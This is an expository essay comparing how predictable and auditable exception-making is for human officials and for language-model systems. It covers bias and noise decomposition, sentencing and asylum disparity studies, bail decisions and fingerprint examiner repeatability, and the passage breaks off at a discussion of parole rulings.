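# Predictability and Auditability of Exception-Making by AI Systems and by People

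## What an exception is and what it means to predict or audit one

Offices, courts and companies run on rules, and nearly all of them sometimes let someone set a rule aside. That may be a judge, a benefits officer, a school principal, or an AI system that an organisation uses to handle cases. Whoever makes the exception can usually give a reason, but it may not be the real one. The people affected have two practical questions. Can an outsider predict which cases will get an exception, and can an outsider find out what pattern the exceptions follow? Legal theorists, psychologists and engineers who test AI systems have all worked on parts of these questions, but they use the same words for different things, so the definitions need some care.

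### One late form

An exception is a decision not to apply a rule to a case that the rule's words cover. For example, a city office pays grants for home repairs, and under the office's rule, applications that arrive after 31 March get no grant. A woman brings hers on 2 April, with a letter from the hospital where she spent the last week of March, and the clerk accepts the application. The clerk has made an exception. If the rule had been written as "after 31 March, unless the applicant was in hospital", the woman would have received the same grant, but the clerk would have been applying the rule.

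Drafters can't anticipate every case that deserves an exception. If they add one for applicants in the hospital, someone whose house flooded may still miss the deadline. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, discusses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's claim that nobody can list every exception to a legal rule. Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, sees a problem beyond drafting. He describes an "always-possible gap" between what people have reason to do, all things considered, and what they have reason to make their rules require. "All things considered" already includes the value of having the rule and the damage a waiver does to it. So the clerk can account for all the damage to the deadline, correctly conclude that the woman should have her grant, and still work for an office that is right to forbid clerks to reason this way, because other clerks will do it badly.

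Alexander calls such rules "entrenched generalizations", a phrase he takes from his fellow legal theorist Frederick Schauer. Late forms generally hold up the budget, and the rule binds the clerk even when a particular late form holds up nothing. The usual defence of binding people this way is that it makes decisions predictable. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, asks the more basic question of whether law has to be a matter of rules, and whether it can be.

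Discretion is permission to decide by judgment where the rules do not settle the matter. If the office handbook also lets clerks accept a late form "for good cause" but does not define good cause, the clerks have discretion. An exception is an act rather than a permission, so either can occur without the other. A clerk can waive the deadline without permission. A clerk can also use discretion without setting a rule aside, for example by deciding whether a smudged signature counts as a signature when the handbook does not mention smudges.

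Now suppose the woman is the clerk's old neighbour, and the clerk would have turned away a stranger who brought the same letter. The clerk writes "hospital stay" in the file. The entry is true and would justify the waiver, but it isn't why the clerk granted it. This is rationalization, which means giving reasons that make a decision look justified but did not produce it.

The clerk need not be lying. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) draws on a large body of experiments to argue that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach, because the wish affects which beliefs and strategies they reason with. But they must be able to construct a justification that seems reasonable. On this account, the neighbour gets her waiver partly because she has a letter to justify it, and without one the clerk would probably refuse her. This makes the auditor's job harder,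 because every waiver on file has a decent reason attached, however the clerk arrived at it. The stranger's case would reveal the favouritism, but his refusal needs no special reason, since the rule itself supplies one.

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defends the habit of making up reasons after acting. In his account, people act from instinct or routine, work out the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and then adopt them, which he considers a useful fiction. Critics doubt that reasons made up this way are right often enough to justify his defense. Prediction depends on whether the clerk sticks to the adopted reason, and hardly at all on whether the reason is a good one. If the clerk comes to believe the note in the file, the next stranger with a hospital letter may well get a waiver, and the reason in the note will then be the real reason for that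 decision, though it wasn't for the first.

### Repeatable, invariant, foreseeable, auditable

People who call a decider "consistent" or "predictable" may mean any of several properties.

- **Repeatability**: the same input gets the same decision when somebody submits it again.
- **Invariance**: the same case gets the same decision when only irrelevant details change, such as wording or the order of the options.
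- **Foreseeability**: an outsider can tell in advance how a case will come out.
- **Auditability**: an outsider can establish, by tests or records, what pattern the decisions follow and what moved them.

Exceptions can be repeatable, invariant to irrelevant changes, predictable or auditable without being all four. A clerk who reads only the top page of each file will refuse the same file twice but grant the waiver if the hospital letter is moved from the back to the front, so this clerk's decisions are repeatable but not invariant. Another clerk waives the deadline whenever the file number ends in 7. Rewording the application or resubmitting it under the same number doesn't change the outcome, but applicants can't predict it until someone compares a few hundred decisions with their file numbers. When an office draws lots in front of a notary, nobody can predict a decision, but anyone can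 read the record and learn exactly what determined it. In a small town where everybody knows that the clerk favours old neighbours, people can predict the waivers well, but they couldn't prove the favouritism to a court because the clerk keeps no notes and refuses to be tested.

To check invariance, an auditor can run a paired test, which means submitting two versions of a case that differ in one feature (neighbour or stranger, say) and comparing the decisions. The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision changes when the auditor changes the input or resubmits it unchanged. The office that draws lots shows why an auditor needs both kinds of run. If its lots favour half of all applicants, rewording every application will flip about half the decisions, which looks like sensitivity to wording, but resubmitting the applications unchanged will also flip about half. The flip rate on identical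 inputs is the noise floor, and only a flip rate above it is evidence that wording affects the decisions.

Other writers divide these concepts differently. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, a study that gave examiners some of the same samples on two occasions, uses "repeatability" for an examiner's agreement with their own earlier conclusions and "reproducibility" for agreement between examiners. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), "consistency" is roughly repeatability, but "predictability" is whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. A system could be predictable in this sense and still make decisions that surprise everyone affected by them.

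### Two claims about AI systems

The AI systems in this comparison are mostly large language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or fragment of a word is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it has an answer. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to compute those likelihoods. Every copy of a model version has the same weights, and answering a question does not change them. The prompt is the text the model starts from, which in the grants office would include the rule, the office's instructions and the woman's file. Temperature is a setting for how much chance affects each pick. Near zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, though even zero does not guarantee the same answer twice.

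One claim is that these facts make the exceptions of AI systems measurable in a way that human exceptions are not. Because all copies share their weights, an auditor who has tested one copy has tested all of them. The auditor can also submit the same file a thousand times, which is hard to do with people. *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) quotes an explanation from *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, that people who recognise a problem repeat their earlier answer to save effort and stay consistent. A model has no memory of the last submission unless somebody puts it in the prompt, and it does not get tired.

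In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that an organisation whose judgments are noisy, meaning they vary when they should not, can sometimes hand simple judgments to a rule or an algorithm. His example was the Apgar score, a checklist for the health of newborns, which he said removes noise among physicians almost perfectly. *(De)Noise* (2024), which is about making human decisions more consistent, describes replacing people with algorithms as the most radical of Kahneman's proposals.

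This claim is modest, because exceptions can be measurable without being right. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* describes teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team keeps missing in the same direction, so a spectator would expect its next shot to land in the same spot. Similarly, a model that wrongly refuses everyone whose hospital letter is in a foreign language treats people unjustly but is easy to predict.

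The argument is weakest where it moves from the checklist to the language model. A language model accepts any text, down to the punctuation, so its input can vary in far more ways than the handful of scores a checklist takes.

The rival claim is that AI exceptions are less predictable than human ones. On this view, a model's verdicts shift with the wording of the prompt and with whatever else is in the context (earlier messages, other documents, the situation the text implies). They may also depend on features that no one thought to vary and that don't appear in the reasons the model gives. The townspeople can forecast their clerk because they share the clerk's sense of what might matter. A clerk may waver more from day to day than any model does and still never turn the woman away because her letter had bullet points in it. An outsider can't rule out that kind of behavior in a model without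 testing it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives some support for the AI half of this claim. It argues that researchers have wrongly treated problems such as sensitivity to prompts and non-determinism from rounding in computer arithmetic as isolated quirks. It also warns that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability, so waiting for the next model may not solve the problem. But the paper is about how dependably AI agents carry out tasks, and supporting the words "than human ones" would require evidence comparing people and models on the same cases.

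Both claims could be true of the same system, since the first is mostly about repeatability and auditability and the second mostly about invariance and foreseeability. They conflict over whether the results of an audit carry over to new conditions. Suppose an auditor runs each test file a thousand times under one set of instructions, and the office rewrites the instructions in June. If small rewordings change the pattern of exceptions, the auditor has very precisely measured a system that the office no longer uses. An audit of a human clerk is much cruder, but supporters of the second claim have to assume that the clerk behaves roughly the same way in June as in May. How steady people are also needs to be measured.

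### Bias, noise and three officials

"Variation" has so far covered several different things, and *Noise* supplies the standard way of separating them. Bias is error in a consistent direction. Noise is unwanted variation among judgments of the same case. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, who apply the book to cancer radiotherapy, give the equation for total error and split noise into two parts, level and pattern, with occasion noise inside the second. Written out in full:

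mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise is variation that occurs because some deciders are harsher on average than others. Pattern noise is variation that occurs because deciders rank or weigh particular cases differently. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one grant reviewer who is tougher than his peers on quantitative proposals and another who is tougher on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is variation in one decider's judgments of the same case at different times.

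Suppose that the grants office now accepts late forms but penalizes them by delaying payment for some number of days, and that three officials each set a penalty for the same three cases.

| | Official A | Official B | Official C | Average for the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Case 2 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Case 3 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| Official's average | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

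Noise is the spread along each row. The rise from 6 to 10 to 14 doesn't count as noise, because the cases differ and presumably deserve different penalties. In case 1, the officials are 1 below, 1 below and 2 above the average. The squares of these differences add up to 6, and dividing by the three officials gives a variance of 2. The same calculation gives 4.67 for case 2 and 2.67 for case 3. The average of the three variances is 3.11, which is noise² for this small system.

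Level noise is the variance of the officials' averages in the bottom row, which are 8, 10 and 12. It comes to 2.67, which leaves 0.44 for pattern noise, and a direct calculation confirms this. If the officials differed only in harshness, A would always be two days below the average for the case, B exactly on it and C two days above. C fits this exactly, but A is one day harsher than expected in case 1 and one day more lenient in case 2, and B is the opposite. These four departures cancel out along every row and column, as they must according to the book Hai-Jew quotes, but their squares add up to 4. Averaged over the nine cells, that gives 4/9, or 0.44.

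So about six-sevenths of the noise here is level noise. An applicant whose form lands on C's desk waits four days longer, on average, than one whose form lands on A's, and the office could fix most of that by recalibrating A and C. Pattern noise has no such easy cure. (In days rather than squared days, total noise is 1.76, level 1.63 and pattern 0.67. Only the squares add up.)

The 0.44 could be stable pattern noise, occasion noise or a mix of the two, and one round of judgments can't show which. Perhaps A is always a little hard on cases like the first, which would be stable pattern noise, or perhaps A had a headache, which would be occasion noise. Suppose the officials judge the same three files again a month later. If all nine numbers come back unchanged, the whole 0.44 was stable. But if A now gives 3, 9 and 12, B gives 7, 9 and 14, and C repeats 8, 12 and 16, then every official's average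 and the total noise of 3.11 stay the same, while each of the four departures changes sign. The departures average to zero over the two rounds, so the 0.44 was all occasion noise. The first table is identical in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, ran into this problem with the people who label test questions for AI systems, and report that occasion noise is hard to separate from what remains after the other components. Occasion noise can also be counted as level noise, for example if C judged all three files on one bad afternoon and seemed harsher than usual because of it.

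A noise audit measures how much deciders disagree when many of them are given the same cases. It is very convenient because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. As Kahneman described it to Nesterak, the auditor gives one realistic case to a set of interchangeable employees, asks them a precise question and looks at the spread of their answers. At an insurance company, the spread among underwriters was about 55 percent, while executives had expected about 10 percent.

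Measuring bias requires knowing the right penalties. If they were 5, 9 and 13 days, the officials would be one day too harsh on average in every case, and mean squared error would be 1 + 3.11 = 4.11. But *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* separates predictive judgments, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, and a penalty for lateness is evaluative. Hai-Jew quotes the book as conceding that its error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments. For most exceptions, then, an auditor can measure the noise but can only argue about the bias.

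The same table can record yes-or-no waivers, with 1 for granted and 0 for refused. An official's average is then the share of waivers he grants, and a case on which the officials split evenly has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible.

A single language model under one fixed prompt has fewer kinds of noise. Its copies are interchangeable, so there is no level noise or stable pattern noise among them, only variation from run to run. The model's average error is a bias that appears everywhere it is used. But noise between deciders can return without any randomness. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* relays the observation that two judges who each follow a fixed rule still produce noise if their rules differ. Two city offices that give the same model differently worded instructions may produce noise in the same way.

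### Variation that nobody minds

Variation counts as a fault only where it is unwanted. Kahneman's standard case, in his talk with Nesterak, is an organisation that wants to speak with one voice. Nobody wants film reviewers to be identical, though. Hesselberg and colleagues say something similar about grant reviewers, whose disagreements partly reflect different expertise, but they also limit how much disagreement is acceptable. They give the example of a thermometer, where two readings taken moments apart may differ by 0.3 °C and still be useful, but not by 3 °C, however good the reason.

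Discretion to make exceptions exists so that decisions can vary from case to case. Variation between clerks on the same case is usually a fault, because the applicant did not choose the clerk. An appeals panel falls in between. A city may appoint three people because they see late forms differently, and want them to disagree until they vote, but it will still not want the verdict to depend on which three were on duty that day.

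## How much human decision-makers differ from one another

The grants office is an invented example, and how much its three officials disagree was chosen to suit the arithmetic. To measure how much real officials disagree, a researcher can run a noise audit with written cases or study records of real decisions in places that assign cases to officials at random. Most of the evidence is about judges, because courts keep good records and prison terms can be compared numerically.

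### The same file on every desk

The insurance audit that Kahneman described to Nesterak used written cases. The typical gap between two underwriters' quotes for the same risk was 55 percent of the two quotes' average. So if one underwriter quoted $725, a colleague might well quote $1,275.

In the autumn of 1979, interviewers visited 264 US federal judges and asked each to sentence the same sixteen imaginary offenders, eight bank robbers and eight fraudsters. The judges read a card on each offender that gave seven facts: the crime, his age, his record, whether he led or followed, whether he pleaded guilty, how much money was involved, and either whether he used a weapon or whether he belonged to a criminal organisation (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981, *Sentence Decisionmaking*). The main analysis covers 208 judges.

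The facts on the cards explained 45 percent of the variance in prison time. Another 21 percent came from differences in how severe judges were on average (level noise). The remaining 34 percent came from interactions, mostly judges reacting differently to the same fact, which accounted for 22.8 percent of the total variance. This is pattern noise, perhaps with some occasion noise mixed in, since each judge saw each card only once. Together, these two kinds of difference between judges explained about as much of the variance as the differences between offenders.

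Dividing the study's sums of squares by its 3,328 sentences (208 judges, 16 cases) gives a level noise of about 2.7 years and a pattern noise of about 2.8 years. The average sentence was seven years.

Judges agreed even less about supervised time and fines. The facts of the case explained 1 percent of the variance in supervised time and 4 percent in fines, while the judges' general habits explained 55 and 38 percent.

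Part of the disagreement was about what prison is for. The interviewers asked what each judge hoped to achieve in four of the cases, and a majority chose the same goal in only three of the sixteen. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than those who wanted to rehabilitate him. But the judges named their goals after they had chosen the sentence, so some of the goals may have been rationalizations, and Clancy and colleagues concede that the pattern doesn't establish that the goal produced the sentence.

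Judges sentencing a case on a card know that nobody will go to prison if they get it wrong, so a busy judge may not think very hard. Clancy and colleagues warn against reading their figures as measures of disparity in real sentences. In defence of the method, they cite earlier research that found sentencing and parole officials relied on no more than about five factors. Clancy and colleagues also ranked four facts by their influence on prison time. The order matched a separate study of real bank robbery sentences exactly, and it matched a study of real fraud sentences except for the offender's age.

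That comparison shows that judges as a group took the cards seriously, but it gives little evidence about whether they would disagree as much in court. The breakdown of the pattern noise is more helpful, because careless answers should scatter about equally over all the facts. The judges' disagreements were concentrated on two, the type of crime (11.7 points) and the offender's record (4.8), while the others contributed between 1 and 2.3 points each. It seems that federal judges really did differ about how bad fraud is compared with bank robbery.

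In an earlier study, fifty judges in the federal courts around New York received identical files by post. In one case the sentences ranged from three years to twenty years with a $65,000 fine. But *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) reports a reanalysis that attributes much of the gap to the judges' different guesses about parole. A judge who expects the parole board to release a man after a third of his term may sentence him to nine years, intending him to serve three. Clancy's interviewers avoided this problem by asking how long the offender should actually serve, and the judges still disagreed.

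The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, published the postal study in 1974. The study found that almost all judges were severe in some cases and lenient in others, compared with their colleagues.

A study by Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett, published in December 2025 and reported by the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, compares sentencing decisions made when the stakes are real. It uses Poland's judicial exam, in which several hundred judges spend six hours working through the same detailed case file and writing a sentence, with their careers depending on the result. Uhl calls the usual survey answers "cheap talk". For a single offender, 54 percent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine. Two judges picked at random would choose the same type of punishment only about four times in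 ten, and they could still disagree about its size. For one theft, the outcomes ranged from dropping the case, or a fine worth six Big Macs, to four months in prison.

Decisions could vary more in ordinary courtrooms than they did in the exam. The candidates were trying to impress examiners, and candidates who guess at the expected response should answer alike.

### Letting chance deal the cases

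Real case files contain everything a judge knows, but no two are alike. If one judge's sentences average two years more than another's, she may be harsher, or she may simply have had worse criminals. A court that assigns cases by lot removes the second explanation, because with enough cases every judge receives about the same mix. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* compares this to a drug trial in which patients go to different judges instead of different drugs. (TRAC is a clearinghouse for government records at Syracuse University.)

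Anderson and colleagues used this method on US federal courts. Some courts drew judges' names from a deck of cards, sometimes shuffled in the dark or sealed with wax to prevent tampering, and others spun envelopes in a hopper. The researchers tested whether the judges in each office had received the same proportions of drug, fraud, violent and other cases, and excluded offices where the proportions were too uneven. The excluded offices were the four already known from interviews to assign cases in other ways, plus nineteen more. This left 77,201 of more than 285,000 cases, from 26 offices. The researchers counted dismissals and acquittals as sentences of zero months, because clerks assign all cases and only some end in conviction.

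Chance can also make the average sentences of two identical judges differ, for example if one happens to draw three extra armed robbers. To measure this effect, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned the sentences from 1986–87 to simulated judges, who therefore did not differ in harshness. The raw index of disparity was still 0.122, compared with 0.154 for the real judges.

So an auditor who relied on the raw figure would mostly be measuring chance. Archival data has a noise floor too, and many alarming comparisons of individual judges ignore it. Anderson and colleagues replaced the raw index with a statistical model that assumes that when a judge is far from the office average, chance probably explains some of the gap. The model gave 0.085 for the same years.

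The index is a Gini coefficient, which here is half the expected gap between two judges in the same office, as a share of the average sentence:

expected gap ÷ average sentence = 2 × Gini

A Gini of 0.085 corresponds to an expected difference of 17 percent between the average sentences of two typical judges. The overall average sentence was 29 months, so the expected difference was 4.9 months.

The judges' 17 percent is not directly comparable with the underwriters' 55 percent. The underwriters' figure compares quotes for the same risk, while the judges' figure compares averages over whole caseloads, so it captures level noise and almost no pattern noise. If Judge A is hard on drugs and soft on fraud while Judge B is the reverse, their averages may be identical and the archive will show no disparity, even though each defendant will have a strong preference about which judge to get. The Federal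 Judicial Center found that most judges are like A and B, so 17 percent is better read as a minimum.

Before 1987, each judge's relative harshness was also fairly steady, with a correlation of 0.7 or more between one two-year period and the next. This helps people who know the judge, such as local defence lawyers, to predict a sentence, but only after the clerk has drawn the card that assigns the case to a judge.

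Asylum adjudicators can differ widely in how often they grant asylum. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 US asylum officers and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges, comparing adjudicators in the same office on applicants of the same nationality. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0 to 68 percent. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 percent chance of asylum with one judge and an 88 percent chance with another in the same building.

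Comparing the two most extreme judges in a court exaggerates the typical gap, and a judge with few cases can look extreme by chance. But chance can't plausibly explain grant rates of 5 and 88 percent in a busy court. Half of the Miami judges also had grant rates for Colombians that differed from the court's average by more than 50 percent. If the average were 40 percent, for example, they would have granted fewer than 20 percent or more than 60 percent of cases. Judges' grant rates were also associated with their gender and previous job, among other things.

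Later figures do not always vary so widely. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* found that denial rates varied considerably among judges in New York, San Francisco and Baltimore, and less among those in Houston and Miami. A narrow range can still hide a bias, since the range will also be narrow in a court where every judge denies nearly every applicant.

When researchers can't rely on random assignment, they compare similar cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates decided whether an arrested person could go home on a personal bond, which requires no money up front, or had to put up a cash bond. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates did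 so only about 55 percent of the time.

Magistrates agreed with one another in 55 percent of the matched cases, a rate Manchanda and colleagues call close to random guessing. But magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all cases, and two people who refused that often without reading the files would agree about 71 percent of the time. The matched cases must therefore differ from the caseload as a whole, probably because they include more close calls. Magistrates agreed with their own decisions 76 percent of the time. The gap between 76 and 55 is more informative than either number because it measures how much less magistrates agreed with one another than with themselves.

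*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) also found differences between judges, using 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for these decisions but doesn't specify how to weigh them. Models trained on one judge's past rulings predicted that judge's decisions better than a general model did, even though the general model had 20 to 100 times as much data. The best single-judge models scored 92.85 percent on F1, a common measure of predictive accuracy, compared with 82.63 percent for the general model.

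Part of that advantage may come from the court rather than the judge. The share of rulings in the dataset that order shared residence ranges from 5.3 percent in Montpellier to 19.7 percent in Pau, so a model trained on a judge in Pau also learns the tendencies of that court. Without random assignment of cases, Zambrano can't fully separate the two effects.

### Exceptions on and off the record

Criminal sentences and asylum grants are mostly uses of discretion rather than exceptions in the strict sense. Exceptions are harder to count, because the person who makes one often has a reason to hide it. For example, a police officer can write a lower speed on a speeding ticket to spare the driver a heavier fine, and the ticket looks like any other.

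The economists Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello have studied the discounts police officers give on speeding tickets. An auditor can tell lenient officers from slow drivers by comparing many tickets. Suppose the fine jumps at ten miles an hour over the limit. Actual speeds vary smoothly, so an officer whose tickets cluster at nine over is probably writing down lower speeds than drivers were going. If a colleague on the same roads has no such cluster, his tickets show roughly how fast people there were driving, and the size of the first officer's cluster measures his leniency. A single ticket at nine over doesn't prove leniency, since some people do drive at that speed.

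Federal judges can make an exception to the sentencing guidelines, called a departure, by imposing a sentence outside the prescribed range. The commission that wrote the guidelines expected judges to depart only rarely for unusual circumstances. Anderson and colleagues report that by the mid-1990s judges made such departures in 10 to 12 percent of cases. Judges also departed in nearly 20 percent of cases because the defendant had helped to prosecute someone else, a type of departure that requires the prosecutor's agreement.

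The rate of these cooperation discounts varied widely by district. In 1994 it was 8.5 percent in Connecticut, where a committee including the chief federal prosecutor had to approve each request, and 49.3 percent in the eastern district of Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania prosecutors may have been more lenient, but defendants aren't assigned to districts at random, so the district may also have had more defendants who could help prosecutors. Comparisons of compassionate release, in which a court shortens a sentence that a prisoner is already serving, have the same problem. Prisoners apply to the court that sentenced them, so a difference between two districts' grant rates could come from the judges, the prisoners or both.

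Some apparent exceptions reflect errors or omissions in the data. For each Texas magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues generated every simple set of rules that fitted the decisions well, and looked for cases that none of them could explain. Depending on the magistrate, these made up 2 to 33 percent of decisions. When the researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these cases, they traced each one to a clerical error, a charge in another county that was missing from the data, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had coded. An auditor with only the database could have mistaken all of the sampled cases for arbitrary decisions.

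### Whether fixed rules shrink the spread

US federal sentencing is the best test available because the rules became much stricter and later looser. In 1984, Congress set up a commission to write guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. They form a grid of 258 boxes, with the offender's record along one side and the seriousness of the crime along the other. Each box gives a range of sentences, with the top at most 25 percent above the bottom.

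Anderson and colleagues found that the expected gap in sentence length between two judges in the same office fell from 17 percent in 1986–87 to 11 percent in 1988–93. The gap in months fell less, from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences had become longer. The Gini coefficient fell by 0.031 (standard error 0.010), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The most cautious comparison, which leaves out 1988 and follows the same judges, gives a drop of 0.016 (standard error 0.013), which could be due to chance.

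It is less clear whether the sentencing guidelines caused the fall in differences between judges. The guidelines did not apply to about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989, because the crimes predated them or because courts were still arguing about whether they were constitutional. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which Congress passed in 1986, contributed to the fall. Because mandatory minimums are also fixed rules, this affects how much credit the guidelines deserve more than it affects whether fixed rules reduce differences between judges.

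Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) studied the same reform in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*. Anderson and colleagues cite a draft of that study in which the identity of the judge explained 2.32 percent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.08 percent ten years later. These figures are much lower than the 21 percent in Clancy's study because real caseloads range from forged cheques to large drug conspiracies, and so much variation between cases makes any judge's share small. A small share of the variance can still mean a difference of several months in a sentence. Earlier researchers had found mixed results, including one who saw disparity rise in two of the three districts he studied.

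The rules loosened in 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used records of almost 400,000 defendants to study how the ruling affected disparities between judges. TRAC reviewed sentences from 2007 to 2011 and found significant unexplained differences between judges in the same courthouse in at least three out of four federal district courts. Because all of these sentences came after the ruling, the review can't show whether the differences had grown. The earlier decline in disparities is only moderate evidence that rules reduce them, since so much else changed in the late 1980s.

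Training seems to reduce differences between decision-makers less than rules do. After the Justice Department's immigration court agency confirmed that asylum decisions varied too much, it introduced more training, mentoring and supervision. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* reports that the disparities had decreased somewhat by 2009 but had risen markedly again by 2016, while the backlog grew and the agency shifted its attention to speed.

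Rules also shift discretion from one decision-maker to another. Under the guidelines, a drug sentence depends heavily on the quantity, and an undercover agent often decides how much to buy. The prosecutor decides what to charge. Anderson and colleagues point out that judges could once correct for an aggressive agent or prosecutor but now mostly can't, so the earlier decisions matter more. An audit of judges alone would show the reform as a success while missing the variation that had moved to agents and prosecutors. How much moved is unknown because defendants are not randomly assigned to undercover agents.

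### Differences that some people would keep

One response to these figures is that some of the variation should exist. Stephen Legomsky's *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice* replied to *Refugee Roulette* in the same volume of the Stanford Law Review. In a 1996 survey cited by Anderson and colleagues, 73 percent of federal district judges considered mandatory guidelines unnecessary, and most of them presumably would not have called their own discretion noise.

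One argument for variation is that local conditions differ. A former federal prosecutor in North Carolina observed that a man convicted of returning to the country after deportation could expect years in prison there but a far lighter sentence in a California border district, where such cases were common. One could reasonably think that each district had found a sentence that suited it, since a border court that gave everyone the North Carolina sentence would fill its prisons with people convicted of this offense. The difference may still be unfair.

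Local conditions don't explain the differences between judges in the main evidence. Anderson and colleagues compared judges within the same office, and Ramji-Nogales and colleagues compared judges in the same building, so the judges in each comparison worked under the same local conditions.

Clancy and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the variance in judges' average prison terms was associated with factors outside the case, mainly the judges' views about the purposes of punishment and whether the system achieved them, along with their politics and region. Where the law leaves open a question such as whether prison deters fraud, judges rely on their own views. Two judges who sincerely disagree about it are not being careless, and training will not make them agree.

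Anderson and colleagues count as disparity only the differences in sentences that come from which judge decides, so they don't have to settle which judge is right. The old gap between sentences for crack and powder cocaine was not disparity in this sense, however unjust it was, because every judge had to apply it. This definition separates noise from bias, so a system can eliminate its disparity and still become worse. Critics made a similar point about the sentencing guidelines, arguing that they had reduced the spread mainly by cutting out lenient sentences and had treated different people too much alike.

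A defendant in a fraud case has grounds to complain if the outcome depends on which judge hears it, even if both judges' values are respectable. In 1940 Robert Jackson, then US attorney general, called the personality of the judge a "purely fortuitous circumstance". A legislature that wanted to allow for both views of fraud could let defendants choose between them, but no legislature would deliberately use a lottery to decide which view applies in full.

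Judges may not know which of their views are theirs alone. Uhl told the Cambridge Institute of Criminology that a judge can be the harshest in the district without realising it, because each assumes the others do the same. Two of the Texas magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of the cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Youth can be a reason to release someone, because he has had less time to learn better, or to hold him, because young men reoffend more. Harris County could defend either policy in public, but it currently has both, and the one applied to a twenty-year-old depends on which magistrate is on duty.

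## How much one person varies with time, order and wording

In Harris County, a defendant's outcome may depend on the day as well as the magistrate. When the same magistrate decided two similar cases, the decisions matched only 76 percent of the time, though some of the mismatches may reflect relevant differences between the cases. To measure occasion noise cleanly, an auditor has to give the same person the same case twice without the person noticing.

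### The same prints, seven months later

Fingerprints suit this kind of test because prints look much alike, so examiners are unlikely to recognize pairs they have seen before. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs of prints each, without telling them that they had compared the same pairs about seven months earlier. Each pair contained a print of the kind people leave accidentally at crime scenes and a clean print from a known person. Examiners could decide that the two came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the comparison was inconclusive.

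When retested, fingerprint examiners repeated 89.1 percent of their identifications and 90.1 percent of their exclusions. Most changes were between a firm answer and an inconclusive one. In one random sample of 265 correct identifications, 20 ended in no conclusion on the retest and 9 became exclusions, meaning the examiner ruled out a finger they had first matched.

Examiners repeated 92 percent of the identifications they had rated medium or easier, but only 69 percent of those they had rated difficult. The lower figure is probably the better guide to exceptions, because a rule settles most easy cases, so the ones where somebody seriously considers a waiver tend to be hard.

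The study can also separate two kinds of noise that a single round of judgments mixes together: differences between examiners, and occasion noise, which is one examiner's inconsistency on the same pair of prints. Suppose an exclusion scores 1 and any other decision scores 0. If a share p of examiners would exclude a given pair, the variance of their scores is p(1 − p), and two examiners picked at random will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), twice the variance. The same formula applies to one examiner who excludes the pair with probability p each time. The rate at which examiners disagree with themselves, divided by the rate at which they disagree with each other, is therefore the share of the noise that is occasion noise. Ulery and colleagues put that share at about 70 percent for prints from different fingers.

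Most of the apparent disagreement between examiners therefore came from individual examiners wavering on borderline prints. Occasion noise probably accounts for less of the disagreement among the judges in the 1979 sentencing study, since judges also differ in their lasting views about punishment.

Other professions do worse than the fingerprint examiners, although the measures differ. Kahneman and three co-authors reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61. When software developers estimated the hours needed for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71 percent on average.

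### Before and after lunch

The best-known evidence on what might cause such swings comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on requests for parole, that eight judges made over 50 days. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch split each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings started each session at about 65 percent and fell to nearly zero by the end.

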